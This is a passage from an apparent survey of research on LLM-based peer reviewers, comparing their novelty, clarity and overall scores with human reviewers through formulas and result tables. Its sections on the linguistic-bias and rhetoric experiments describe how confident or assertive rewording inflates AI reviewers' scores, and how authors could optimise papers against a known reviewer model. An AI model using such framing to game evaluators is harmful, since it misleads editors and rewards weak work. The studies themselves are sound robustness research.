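This scoring favours praise, because a claim that a paper is novel gets support whenever the search finds nothing very similar, while a claim that it isn't novel needs a specific earlier paper. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues found that positive claims were better supported than negative ones for every reviewer, human or automated. SEA, which praised novelty most often, came first, and the much more sceptical DeepReviewer came last, so the ranking may partly reflect how often each system disagrees with the authors. The support ratings are also uncertain, since agreement between the language model that produces them and human experts was only 0.33 after correcting for chance.

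On the same benchmark, human reviews of accepted papers scored 0.051 higher on novelty than human reviews of rejected papers, a small but significant difference. None of the five automated reviewers showed a significant difference between accepted and rejected papers. Their comments could be well grounded in the literature and still be of little use to an editor deciding which papers to accept.

*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' comments on novelty with those of human reviewers. It uses 1,684 papers from a 2023 conference on language processing. Each of 19 models read extracted sentences in which a paper's authors describe what is new, then wrote positive, neutral and negative comments on the paper's novelty.

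*Coverage* is the share of the human reviewers' points that closely match something the model wrote. GPT-4o covered 23% of them, GPT-5 16%, the larger CycleReviewer 22% and the larger DeepReviewer 12%. A version of SEA had the best result without examples or search, at 26%. These low figures are hard to judge because Wu and colleagues don't report how much of one human's review another human covers. The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 raised mostly different points about the same papers, so human coverage might not be very high either.

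A second measure, which they call *correctness*, compares the mix of positive, neutral and negative comments. If *p*ᵢ is the model's share of comments of type *i* and *t*ᵢ the human share,

correctness = 1 − ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ|.

If the human comments on a paper are 60% positive, 10% neutral and 30% negative, and the model's are 80%, 10% and 10%, the model scores 1 − ½(0.2 + 0 + 0.2), or 0.8. On the benchmark, GPT-4o scored 0.70 and GPT-5 only 0.48. But a program that wrote the same typical mix of comments about every paper could score well without reading the papers, and the benchmark doesn't include such a baseline.

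Without examples or search, 15 of the 19 models beat human reviewers on *relevance*, which measures how closely the comments follow the authors' description. GPT-4o scored 3.70 out of 5 and human reviewers 2.79. This gap mostly shows that GPT-4o stays close to what the authors wrote, while humans bring in outside knowledge. The models also did not see the rest of the paper, and most of the papers had been accepted, so the benchmark contains few cases where the novelty claim failed.

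### Whether searching the literature helps

A search can improve a novelty score only if it finds the right papers. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) tests the search step of the Idea Novelty Checker, a program that judges research ideas against earlier work. It compares the ten papers the full pipeline picked, after a language model re-ranked the search results, with the first ten from each of two plain searches. A search for matching text passages found 8.6% of the pipeline's picks, and a keyword search found 5.2%. The pipeline's picks aren't necessarily the right ones, but a program that reads only the top search results will see a very different set of papers.

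The most encouraging result comes from *GraphMind* (da Silva, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a tool for assessing novelty could tell ICLR and NeurIPS papers with high originality scores from those with low ones. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash, the full tool was right 74% of the time, compared with 69% without the related papers. Gemini with only the title and abstract was right 53% of the time.

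The published figures are consistent with a test set of 100 papers, half of them original. At that size, the gain from related papers is five papers and could be chance. The kind of search also mattered. When the models did their own web searches instead of using GraphMind's, Gemini scored 68%, but GPT-4o scored 66%, down from 69% with no search. The labels for 2024 and 2025 are also uncertain, because ICLR's forms for those years had no originality score and the labels must be based on something else.

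Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, ran a larger and better controlled test with newer models. They searched the text of ICLR 2026 reviews for statements about originality. A paper counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was in the top tenth of papers in its area. Papers that met the opposite conditions counted as not novel. Language models then judged from the abstract whether each paper was novel.

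Adding the abstracts of five related papers raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for novel and non-novel papers, from 70.7 to 76.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 66.6 to 72.6 for GPT-5.4. The abstracts made no significant difference for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, which already had the highest score without them, at 80.5.

Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which search had turned a right answer into a wrong one, to find out why it helped so little. One paper combined two known concepts, and both the human reviewers and the model at first judged the combination novel. After the model received one paper on each concept, it classified the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients, although neither paper described the combination. In another case, the model first classified an idea as a mixture of known parts. It then judged the idea novel when the five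 papers it received didn't contain those parts, as if those papers were the whole literature.

A stronger search didn't solve the problem. In a test where AI-written ideas replaced the less novel human papers, GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web search, scored 78. That was 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the simple five-paper search, and it cost ten times as much. Two specialised novelty checkers, including the AI Scientist's, did worse than the cheapest plain prompt.

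Prompt wording mattered much more than search. In another task, the models were asked to choose the more novel of two ideas, one from a human paper and one written by AI. One prompt included a sentence stating that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Removing that sentence lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed its answer on 55.8% of the pairs. The removal affected other models far less, so a prompt that works for one model may fail for another.

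Wu and colleagues also tested search on NovBench. It lowered coverage for 14 of the 19 models. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Correctness without search | Correctness with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 22% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 17% | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | 23% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| CycleReviewer 70B | 22% | 15% | 0.63 | 0.49 |
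| DeepReviewer 14B | 12% | 12% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| SEA-E | 26% | 27% | 0.68 | 0.60 |

When search results were added to the prompt, GPT-5's mix of praise and criticism became much more like that of human reviewers, while the fine-tuned models' mix became less like it. Search results make the prompt longer and change its format, and fine-tuned models often perform poorly on unfamiliar prompts, so their decline may have little to do with novelty.

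The effect on decisions is just as uneven. When Sahu and colleagues added a literature summary to ReviewerToo, the F1 for accept-or-reject decisions rose from 64.8 to 70.7 for the experimentalist role and from 69.9 to 71.9 for the theorist, but fell from 70.5 to 68.2 for a role focused on teaching and clarity. DeepReviewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked papers only slightly better when they could search.

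The literature a program retrieves may also have little effect on its scores. RAG-Novelty predicted human novelty scores better than any other program Liu and Zhai tested. When they gave it a summary of the literature for a different, randomly chosen paper, its correlation with the human scores stayed practically the same, at 0.68 for technical novelty and 0.58 for empirical novelty. When they put an exact copy of the paper into the pool of earlier work, RAG-Novelty did not reliably lower the paper's novelty score.

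## Predicting clarity and presentation

The results so far only weakly support the idea that clarity is the easiest criterion to predict. It should be the easiest because a reviewer can judge it from the paper alone, without searching the literature or rerunning experiments. Automated reviewers did rank papers slightly better by presentation than by soundness or contribution. But the AAAI system missed more planted flaws in presentation than in correctness, and exposition scores in the finance study predicted publication with one prompt but not with another.

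Clarity also depends on the reader. A person who meets an undefined symbol on page 3 may struggle to follow the argument and be tired and annoyed by the time they reach the definition on page 9. A language model has the whole paper in its context when it writes its review, so it can connect the symbol with its definition, and it doesn't get tired. It may therefore give a high presentation score to a paper that human reviewers found exhausting.

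### Figures and layout

According to *FMMD* (2026), which presents a dataset of open peer reviews, human reviewers usually look at a paper's tables and figures before they read the text closely, while automated reviewing still relies mostly on text. A program that receives only extracted text can't detect an unreadable chart or a figure five pages from the paragraph that discusses it. Extraction can also scramble a table or an equation, and the program may then treat the errors as flaws in the paper.

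In MMReview, Gao and colleagues gave models each paper as text, as text with figures, and as page images, but the results don't show whether seeing the pages helps. About half of the models that received page images probably gave every paper the same presentation score. The task also defines presentation as clear language and logical organisation, so even perfect predictions would be little evidence of how well models judge figures.

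Alharbi compared LLM reviews of 165 ICLR 2026 papers generated with and without the papers' figures. Adding figures raised the overall scores from Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 0.5 to 0.9 points and those from Pixtral-Large by 0.1 to 0.2. Scores rose in every group of papers, including the clearly rejected ones, so the figures seem to have made scoring more lenient without helping the models distinguish stronger papers from weaker ones.

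When given no figures, the models still described figures in half of their reviews, although they had been told to write "not assessable". A comment on a figure in an automated review therefore does not prove that the model saw it. Neither result shows whether figures make presentation scores more accurate, because Alharbi collected only overall scores and the AI Scientist's developers tested the effect of figures only on their reviewer's decisions.

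### High scores and machine-written prose

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that reviews written entirely by language models gave higher presentation scores than human reviews did at every level of paper quality, as measured by the rating in one held-out human review. The models' scores hardly rose as quality increased. Noise in that single human rating would flatten the trend somewhat for any reviewer, but scores that are both high and flat suggest that most papers got the same good mark. Soundness and contribution scores followed the same pattern.

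Models may also favour prose like their own. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers compared papers by LLMs with papers by people on the same topics. The LLM's paper got the higher score in 66% of the pairs and the human's in 26%. The reviewers accepted 78% of the LLM-written papers and 49% of the human ones. But these papers differed in their ideas and results as well as their prose, so the prose may not have caused the gap.

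### The linguistic-bias experiment

Comparing versions of the same paper avoids that problem. In an October 2026 study, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, drawn evenly from 21 subject areas, in four ways. One version imitated the academic English of native speakers. Another imitated that of non-native speakers, with a narrower vocabulary and less varied sentences but no grammatical errors. The third expressed high confidence, using more "boosters" such as "clearly", and the fourth expressed low confidence, using more "hedges" such as "may".

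The rewriting instructions required the claims, results, numbers, citations and technical terms to stay the same and the length to change little. Between 57% and 80% of the sentences were unchanged, depending on the version. Six models then reviewed the papers from text that included tables, equations and captions but no figures. They scored soundness, significance, evidence and clarity from 1 to 4 and the whole paper from 1 to 10.

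Native and non-native versions got nearly the same overall scores, with no significant difference for any model. Four of the six models scored the native version higher on clarity 1.3 to 2.1 times as often as the non-native one, while scores on the other criteria hardly changed. The language therefore mostly affected clarity scores, as it should. When the prompt told GPT-5.5 to give substantial weight to style, it scored the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, so the rewrites were different enough to have a larger effect.

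Confidence had a much broader effect. The table gives the average overall scores and the share of papers that passed a 4.5 threshold in only one of the two versions.

| Reviewer | Original | High confidence | Low confidence | Passed only with high confidence | Passed only with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
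| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models gave the confident version a higher average score, by between 0.14 and 0.78 points. They also scored it higher more often than the cautious version on soundness, significance and evidence. Macharla Vasu and colleagues report these criterion results as ratios rather than points. The shifts were small for any one paper, with fewer than 4% of the pairs differing by two points or more on a criterion.

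A change of wording significantly raised clarity scores for only three of the models. Among the other models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL gave higher scores for the science after the change, but not clearly higher scores for the writing.

Most of this effect is a penalty for hedging. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, probably far more than most authors would use, compared with 1.5 in the originals. The confident versions scored significantly higher than the originals only with GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, and by about 0.1 points. In a follow-up with three of the models, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered their scores, but adding boosters (words that express confidence) to the cautious versions also lowered theirs.

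Part of the penalty may be fair, because an author who writes that a method "may" help is claiming less than one who writes that it helps. The rewrites also sometimes changed the meaning slightly. In one published example, the statement that a rewrite "should preserve" a paper's content became a statement that it "preserves" it, which turns a requirement into a fact. The experiment shows that wording can change scores for soundness and evidence while the reported results stay the same, but not that every such score change is a mistake.

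### The rhetoric experiment

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested more kinds of wording on fewer papers. It used 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in 12 ways, moving each of six style features in two opposite directions. The reviewers were Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

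The rewriters were told to preserve the methods, settings, reported values and findings, and a program checked for changes to citations, code and most equations. But they could reword captions, revise tables and present the results differently, so the versions may differ in more than wording, and content was less tightly controlled than in the linguistic-bias experiment.

The table shows how many points higher the positive version scored than the negative one, averaged over all reviewers and both rewriters. Presentation, soundness and contribution are scored on ICLR's four-point scale.

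| Feature | Positive version | Presentation | Soundness | Contribution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty stance | claims novelty more assertively | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Evidence framing | stresses the reported comparisons | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Scope framing | describes the scope more broadly | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Contribution salience | announces the contributions explicitly | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
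| Technical register | uses more formal technical language | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Linguistic complexity | uses more sophisticated words and syntax | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The first three features changed contribution scores by about 0.2 points, at least three times as much as they changed presentation scores. Averaged over all reviewers, rewriters and prompts, the version with more assertive novelty claims scored higher overall than the less assertive version for 117 of the 120 papers. Changes in the overall score correlated at up to 0.80 with changes in contribution but never above 0.30 with changes in presentation, so the higher scores evidently weren't just due to papers becoming easier to read.

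Linguistic complexity is the feature most closely related to reader fatigue. More sophisticated language lowered presentation scores by 0.05 points compared with the originals, and simpler language raised them by 0.02, so dense prose had only a slight effect on the models' scores. Without human scores for the same versions, it's impossible to know whether people would have reacted more strongly.

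Presentation scores may also have moved little because the models hardly varied them. The average presentation score on the original papers was 3.30 out of 4. Under a stricter prompt that required concrete evidence for high ratings, average soundness fell from 3.12 to 2.81 and contribution from 3.18 to 2.68, while presentation fell only to 3.26.

The stricter prompt also included an instruction not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment, but presentation still affected the scores. The gap in overall scores between the two versions grew from 0.47 to 0.72 for evidence framing and from 0.47 to 0.61 for novelty stance. The gap may have grown because the stricter scores were further from the top of the scale and had more room to rise.

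The LLM reviewers showed little sign of a general preference for machine-written prose. Averaged over all 12 versions, rewriting changed the overall score by only 0.003 points under the standard prompt. GPT-5.5 raised its scores less for its own positive rewrites (0.09 points on average) than for those by Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17). Claude Sonnet 5 gave most rewrites lower scores than the originals, including those by Opus 4.8, a model from the same company. However, many authors may already have polished the originals with a language model, which would make such a preference hard to detect.

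### Whether human reviewers react the same way

Neither research group gave the rewritten papers to human reviewers, so the experiments can't show whether models are easier to sway than people. Macharla Vasu and colleagues do cite evidence that wording also affects people. In an experiment by Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), academics rated the same content lower when it was in non-native-like English, although the researchers tested only abstracts and call the evidence preliminary. Saposnik and colleagues (2014) found that submissions to the medical journal *Stroke* from non-English-speaking countries received lower priority scores and were less likely to be accepted, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

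If the same is true of conference reviewers, language models may treat non-native authors more fairly than people do, at least when the grammar is correct. The evidence on confident language is thinner. Sayegh and colleagues (2024) found a modest association between writing style and reviewers' recommendations in a simulated review, but this doesn't show that style influenced the recommendations. Kousha and Thelwall (2026) found that, in many fields, linguistic complexity and text length were more strongly associated with ChatGPT's evaluations of research than with experts' evaluations. This suggests that models rely more on surface features than experts do, though it doesn't test the effect of confident language.

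### Papers polished for the reviewer

A model can agree well with human scores and still have this problem. In the linguistic-bias experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had come closer to the human overall scores than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, also favoured confident wording most consistently. It scored the confident version higher seven times as often as the cautious one, and ten times as often on clarity alone.

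These two results are compatible because, as Li and colleagues point out, stronger papers often have more polished and confident writing. A model that partly judges the writing will therefore often agree with reviewers who judged the research. This agreement breaks down when researchers learn to write weak papers in the same way. A model could match human clarity scores closely on ordinary submissions and still be unreliable on papers polished to appeal to the model.

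How much an author could gain depends on the rewriting model and the review prompt. When Claude Opus 4.8 applied all six positive changes at once, the average overall score rose by 0.29 points under the standard prompt and 0.46 under the strict one. A second round of rewriting increased the gains to 0.41 and 0.62. GPT-5.5's first round of combined rewrites raised scores by only 0.02 and 0.05. In one of the most favourable combinations, with Opus 4.8 rewriting and GPT-5 mini reviewing under the strict prompt, the share of papers that scored at least 6 rose by 20 percentage points.

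These averages include the rewrites that lowered a paper's score. An author who could run the same reviewer before submitting would discard those and submit the best version, and so could probably gain more. Li and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues (2026) on a program that automatically searches for favourable ways to present a paper without changing its methods, figures, proofs or results. Accuracy on untouched papers is weak evidence of how a model will score submissions whose authors know which model will review them.

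## Predicting the overall score

An overall score could be easier to predict than the criterion scores beside it on the form. It reflects all the criteria, so some of the random error in each should cancel out, and its scale usually has more steps, so fewer papers tie. Suppose a program gives *k* criterion scores with equal spread, each with a correlation of *v* with the human overall score and *c* with each of the other criterion scores. Their average then has a correlation with the human overall score of

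*v* √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)).

With three scores, *v* = 0.30 and *c* = 0.5, this is 0.37. If *c* is 0.9, it is only 0.31, because three nearly identical scores contain little more information than one.

The evidence is mixed on whether the overall score is easier to predict than the individual criteria. DeepReviewer predicted it about as well as the three criteria, with a rank correlation of 0.36 for the overall score and 0.32 to 0.38 for the criteria. DeepSeek-V3.2, given only the paper and the review form, predicted the overall score better (0.38) than any criterion (0.30 to 0.33).

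In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict scores from a paper's title and abstract. For NeurIPS papers, the rank correlation was 0.25 for the overall score and 0.13 for impact. When they pooled papers from every conference and workshop on OpenReview, the correlation fell to 0.01 for the overall score but was still 0.12 for impact. They suggest that standards differ between conferences, so the same paper could get quite different overall scores at two of them.

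### What drives the overall score

*FARS* (Tang, Sun et al., 2026) describes a system that chooses research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers without human help. The system produced 166 papers on AI. Volunteers, mostly PhD students, reviewed 140 of them on a form modelled on ICLR's. The table shows the correlation between each criterion score and the same reviewer's overall score across the 282 valid reviews. The last column gives its square.

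| Criterion | Average score (1–4) | Correlation with overall score | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 2.00 | 0.74 | 55% |
| Soundness | 2.15 | 0.65 | 43% |
| Presentation | 2.46 | 0.45 | 20% |

The shares add up to 118%, so the criterion scores must overlap, perhaps through a halo effect. The correlations therefore don't show how much weight reviewers give each criterion. The papers were also weak, with no overall score above 6 and no contribution score of 4. Reviewers reported using a language model in 74.5% of the reviews, mostly to polish or summarise text.

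Still, contribution was also the strongest predictor of the overall score in Kitch and Shah's analysis of ordinary ICLR 2026 papers. Presentation's rank among the predictors is less certain. Hoepner and colleagues found that impact and clarity correlated most strongly with the overall score across reviews on OpenReview.

The overall score can also reflect problems that aren't visible in the paper. The FARS reviewers had access to each paper's code and experiment logs, and checked for fabricated results and invented citations, among other things. They flagged such problems in 43.5% of the reviews that gave an overall score of 0 and 2.0% of those that gave a 6. A program that reads only the manuscript would miss some of these problems.

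Contribution matters most to the overall score and is among the hardest criteria to predict. If a program reproduced a FARS reviewer's presentation scores perfectly but had no other information, its scores would have a correlation of 0.45 with that reviewer's overall scores. Reproducing the contribution scores would give 0.74. Programs have the most trouble with the level of contribution scores, which they usually set too high, but they rank papers by contribution about as well as by soundness. Because the criteria overlap, a program can also partly predict the overall score from a paper's general quality, without judging its contribution separately.

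### The Stanford Agentic Reviewer

Jiang and Ng built the Stanford Agentic Reviewer to give authors quick feedback. It converts a paper's PDF to text and writes search queries about related methods, competing solutions and relevant benchmarks. It selects the most relevant papers from the results and either uses their abstracts or summarises their full text. It then writes a review based on the original paper and these summaries.

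For the overall score, the language model doesn't choose a number directly. It scores the paper on seven dimensions: originality, the importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity, value to the research community, and how well the paper relates itself to earlier work. A linear regression then combines them:

overall score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*s*₁ + *b*₂*s*₂ + … + *b*₇*s*₇,

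where *s*₁ to *s*₇ are the seven scores and the *b* values are weights chosen to fit human scores. Jiang and Ng fitted the weights on 150 ICLR 2025 submissions and tested the result on 147 others. If human reviewers care most about originality, the regression can give it more weight without anyone having to explain this to the language model. But the seven scores probably overlap a good deal, so 150 papers may be too few to pin down each weight.

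On the test papers, the program's scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's scores, while two human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.41 with each other. With 147 papers, the program's true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.54, so the difference of 0.01 is not evidence that the program does better than a human reviewer.

By the attenuation formula, the program's score would correlate at about 0.66 with the average opinion of a very large panel, compared with 0.64 for a single reviewer and 0.82 for the average of three. The program was about as informative as one reviewer, but less informative than a typical panel of three. The comparison may slightly understate the program's relative accuracy, because the human reviewers had discussed the papers before settling on these scores.

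The program did worse at predicting acceptance, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.84 for one human score. Jiang and Ng point out that this comparison favours the human because the human's score had influenced the decision. A fairer test would need an extra reviewer whose score the area chair never saw.

### Scoring the parts first

No published test seems to have compared a direct overall score with one combined from seven part scores on the same papers. Jiang and Ng report results only for the combined score. Even if the combined score beat a direct one, the gain could come from fitting the weights to human scores rather than from dividing the judgement into parts. A good test would use one model and compare a direct overall score, a plain average of the seven scores and a weighted average on the same papers.

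The indirect evidence gives little reason to expect a large gain. In the finance study, GPT-4o's overall score predicted publication no better than its correctness score alone. A regression could in principle do better by giving uninformative scores little weight. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* cites Li and colleagues (2026), who reported that giving LLM reviewers official conference guidelines could improve their agreement with humans, but giving them rigid scoring rubrics could reduce it.

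In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea, dividing the reading into steps. In their system, Multi-Layered Review (MLR), Claude Sonnet 4 reads a paper first for an outline, then for the details and weaknesses, and a third time to write the review and score. They compared this with a version that put all three sets of instructions in one prompt. The correlation with the average human score was 0.66 for three passes and 0.67 for one prompt at ICLR 2025, 0.45 and 0.52 at ICML 2025, and 0.43 and 0.41 at NeurIPS 2024. Dividing the reading made no consistent difference, but the comparison doesn't show whether dividing the score would.

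They also had another model, GPT-4.1, guess scores from the text of the reviews. For the AI Scientist's reviewer, the guessed scores correlated more strongly with human scores than the program's own scores did at ICLR (0.54 vs. 0.46) and ICML (0.44 vs. 0.37), but less strongly at NeurIPS (0.33 vs. 0.45). The written reviews therefore seem to contain most of the information about a paper that is in the program's scores.

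### Why the reported correlations differ so much

Published correlations between automated and human overall scores range from near zero to about 0.7. They vary partly because some studies compare against a single reviewer's score, which is noisier than an average. The averaging formula above can correct for this, with *k* as the number of reviewers and *c* as the correlation between two of them. The last column of the table estimates each program's correlation with the average of four reviewers, or repeats the researchers' figure if they already used an average.

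| Source | Program | Papers | Reported correlation | Human score used | Against an average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoepner and colleagues | AI Scientist's reviewer | 200, ICLR 2024 | 0.16 | average | 0.16 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60, ICLR 2026 | 0.12 | one reviewer | 0.19 |
| Baumann and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 60, ICLR 2026 | 0.26 | one reviewer | 0.42 |
| Jiang and Ng | Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 147, ICLR 2025 | 0.42 (rank) | one reviewer | 0.56 |
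| Teo and colleagues | MLR | 100, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | average | 0.66 |

The correction matters most for GPT-5.1, because human reviewers agreed so little in 2026. The remaining differences partly reflect the age and design of the systems. The AI Scientist's reviewer is the oldest in the table, and its 0.16 is close to the 0.18 that its developers reported in 2024 for other ICLR papers. On the same 200 papers, Hoepner and colleagues' small network reached 0.33, although it read only the title and abstract and so couldn't check proofs or experiments. Unlike the AI Scientist's reviewer, it had learned from past scores.

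The choice of papers also matters, because Teo and colleagues used equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, while ICLR rejects most submissions. MLR also had access to web search, and the ICLR 2025 decisions were public. There is no evidence that it looked them up, but they would have helped a great deal. In Baumann and colleagues' data on 14,081 ICLR 2026 papers, the average human score had a correlation of 0.56 with the decision. A program using only the decision to give every accepted paper one score and every rejected paper a lower one would therefore also have a correlation of 0.56 with the average human score.

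### Adding a model to the panel

PRAIB, the benchmark by Żurawicki and colleagues, measures agreement by calculating Krippendorff's alpha for each paper's human reviewers, then again with a model's score added. It uses 100 papers from ICLR and 100 from NeurIPS for each year from 2021 to 2025.

This method dilutes the model's effect. ICLR papers had about four human reviewers, who form six pairs. Adding a model makes ten pairs, only four of which include the model. If alpha is roughly an average over pairs,

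alpha with the model ≈ 0.6 × human alpha + 0.4 × alpha between the model and a human.

The last column shows each model's estimated agreement with a single human reviewer at ICLR, based on this approximation and averaged over the five years.

| Model | Human reviewers only | With the model added | Estimated model–human alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
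| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.34 | 0.14 | −0.18 |

GPT-5 seems to agree with a human reviewer slightly more than another human does. At NeurIPS, adding it raised alpha from 0.24 to 0.26. At ICLR, its advantage shrank from 0.023 in 2021 to 0.004 in 2025. The decline could mean that GPT-5 had memorized some of the older papers and their reviews, but with 100 papers a year it could also be chance.

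Alpha falls when a model's scores are higher or lower overall than the human reviewers' scores, even if the model puts the papers in the right order. DeepSeek-V3 gave 59% of all papers an 8, which accounts for much of its poor result. Qwen and Gemma may still be able to rank papers despite their alpha values near zero.

The fine-tuned OpenReviewer-8B came close to human agreement, although it missed nearly all the planted errors in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues. Its estimated alpha was lower for 2025 (0.19), and it is least likely to have seen that year's reviews in training.

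### Models that agree with each other

Baumann and colleagues argue that AI reviewers' judgments are too similar. On 60 ICLR 2026 papers, the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.49, while those of two human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.14. The models' agreement with humans was weak in absolute terms, as the researchers say, but GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.26 with a human reviewer was higher than the correlation between two humans, and Claude's 0.12 was about the same.

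High agreement between models doesn't by itself mean that they share a bias. Two very good reviewers would also agree, because both would recognise the better papers. The attenuation formula can help to separate the two explanations. Using the correlation of 0.18 between human reviewers across ICLR 2026, GPT-5.1 would have a correlation of 0.61 with the average opinion of a very large human panel, and Claude 0.28. If that opinion were all the two models had in common, the correlation between their scores would be

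0.61 × 0.28 = 0.17.

The actual figure was 0.49, so the models probably share scoring tendencies that human reviewers don't. With only 60 papers, all of these numbers are rough, and the true value behind the 0.49 could be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.66. If these numbers are about right, averaging the two models' scores would match human opinion less closely than using GPT-5.1 alone (0.52 compared with 0.61), and a second model would be a poor substitute for a second reviewer.

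Baumann and colleagues also compared reviews actually submitted to ICLR 2026. On 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one that detection software labelled as fully AI-generated, the average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.82 and the average AI score with an AUC of 0.71. Part of this gap is probably because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones to average. On the 1,850 papers with at least two of each, the AUCs were closer, at 0.80 for human scores and 0.75 for AI scores. Combining all the reviews gave the best result, an AUC of 0.88 on both sets of papers. However, area chairs had seen all these scores before deciding, so the combined result doesn't show that AI scores add insight.

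### Telling posters from orals

Conferences also choose a few accepted papers for talks, called orals, while most of the others appear as posters. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* compares scores for 100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2026, matched by topic. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once, without web search and with the decision removed from the PDF.

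All three models gave accepted papers significantly higher scores than rejected ones. Dividing *U* from the study's Mann–Whitney test by the number of pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper gives the AUC. The published *U* and *p* values don't fit 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers, but they do fit 100 and 50. If those were the real numbers, the AUCs were 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the average human score. The human AUC is high partly because the decisions were based on the human scores. The sample also made accepted and rejected papers easier to tell apart, since orals were a third of its papers but less than 2% of the ICLR submissions it was drawn from.

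None of the models gave orals significantly higher scores than posters. GPT-5.4 and Claude each had a median score of 6 for both groups, and Gemini had a median of 8 for both. The median of the average human scores was 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for orals.

The models' trouble picking out the ICLR orals may be due as much to how orals are chosen as to the models themselves. The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 mostly picked different papers for talks and other special attention, so a new human panel might also have trouble picking out the ICLR orals. The models were also at a disadvantage because each gave a single score on a scale with two-point steps, which leaves many ties, while an average of several reviewers' scores can fall between those steps.

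### Restriction of range

Reviewers at ACL 2023 agreed much less on accepted papers alone than on all papers together. This is an example of *restriction of range*. Correlations usually fall when a test includes only papers of similar quality, because the papers differ less but the errors in their scores stay just as large.

Let *r* be the correlation across all papers, and let *u* be the standard deviation of the human scores in the narrower group divided by their standard deviation across all papers. If the relationship is a straight line and the program's errors have the same spread everywhere, the correlation in the narrower group is

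*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If the correlation between the program's scores and human scores is *r* = 0.59 on one set of papers, it falls to 0.34 on a set whose human scores have half the standard deviation, even though the program is no worse at judging a paper.

Teo and colleagues report separate correlations for accepted and rejected papers, using scores that GPT-4.1 guessed from the review texts. The rows for human reviews show how well GPT-4.1 could recover the average human score from the text of those reviews.

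| Conference | Reviews | All papers | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | MLR | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| ICLR 2025 | AI Scientist's reviewer | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| ICLR 2025 | human | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| ICML 2025 | MLR | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| ICML 2025 | AI Scientist's reviewer | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| ICML 2025 | human | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | MLR | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
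| NeurIPS 2024 | AI Scientist's reviewer | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | human | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

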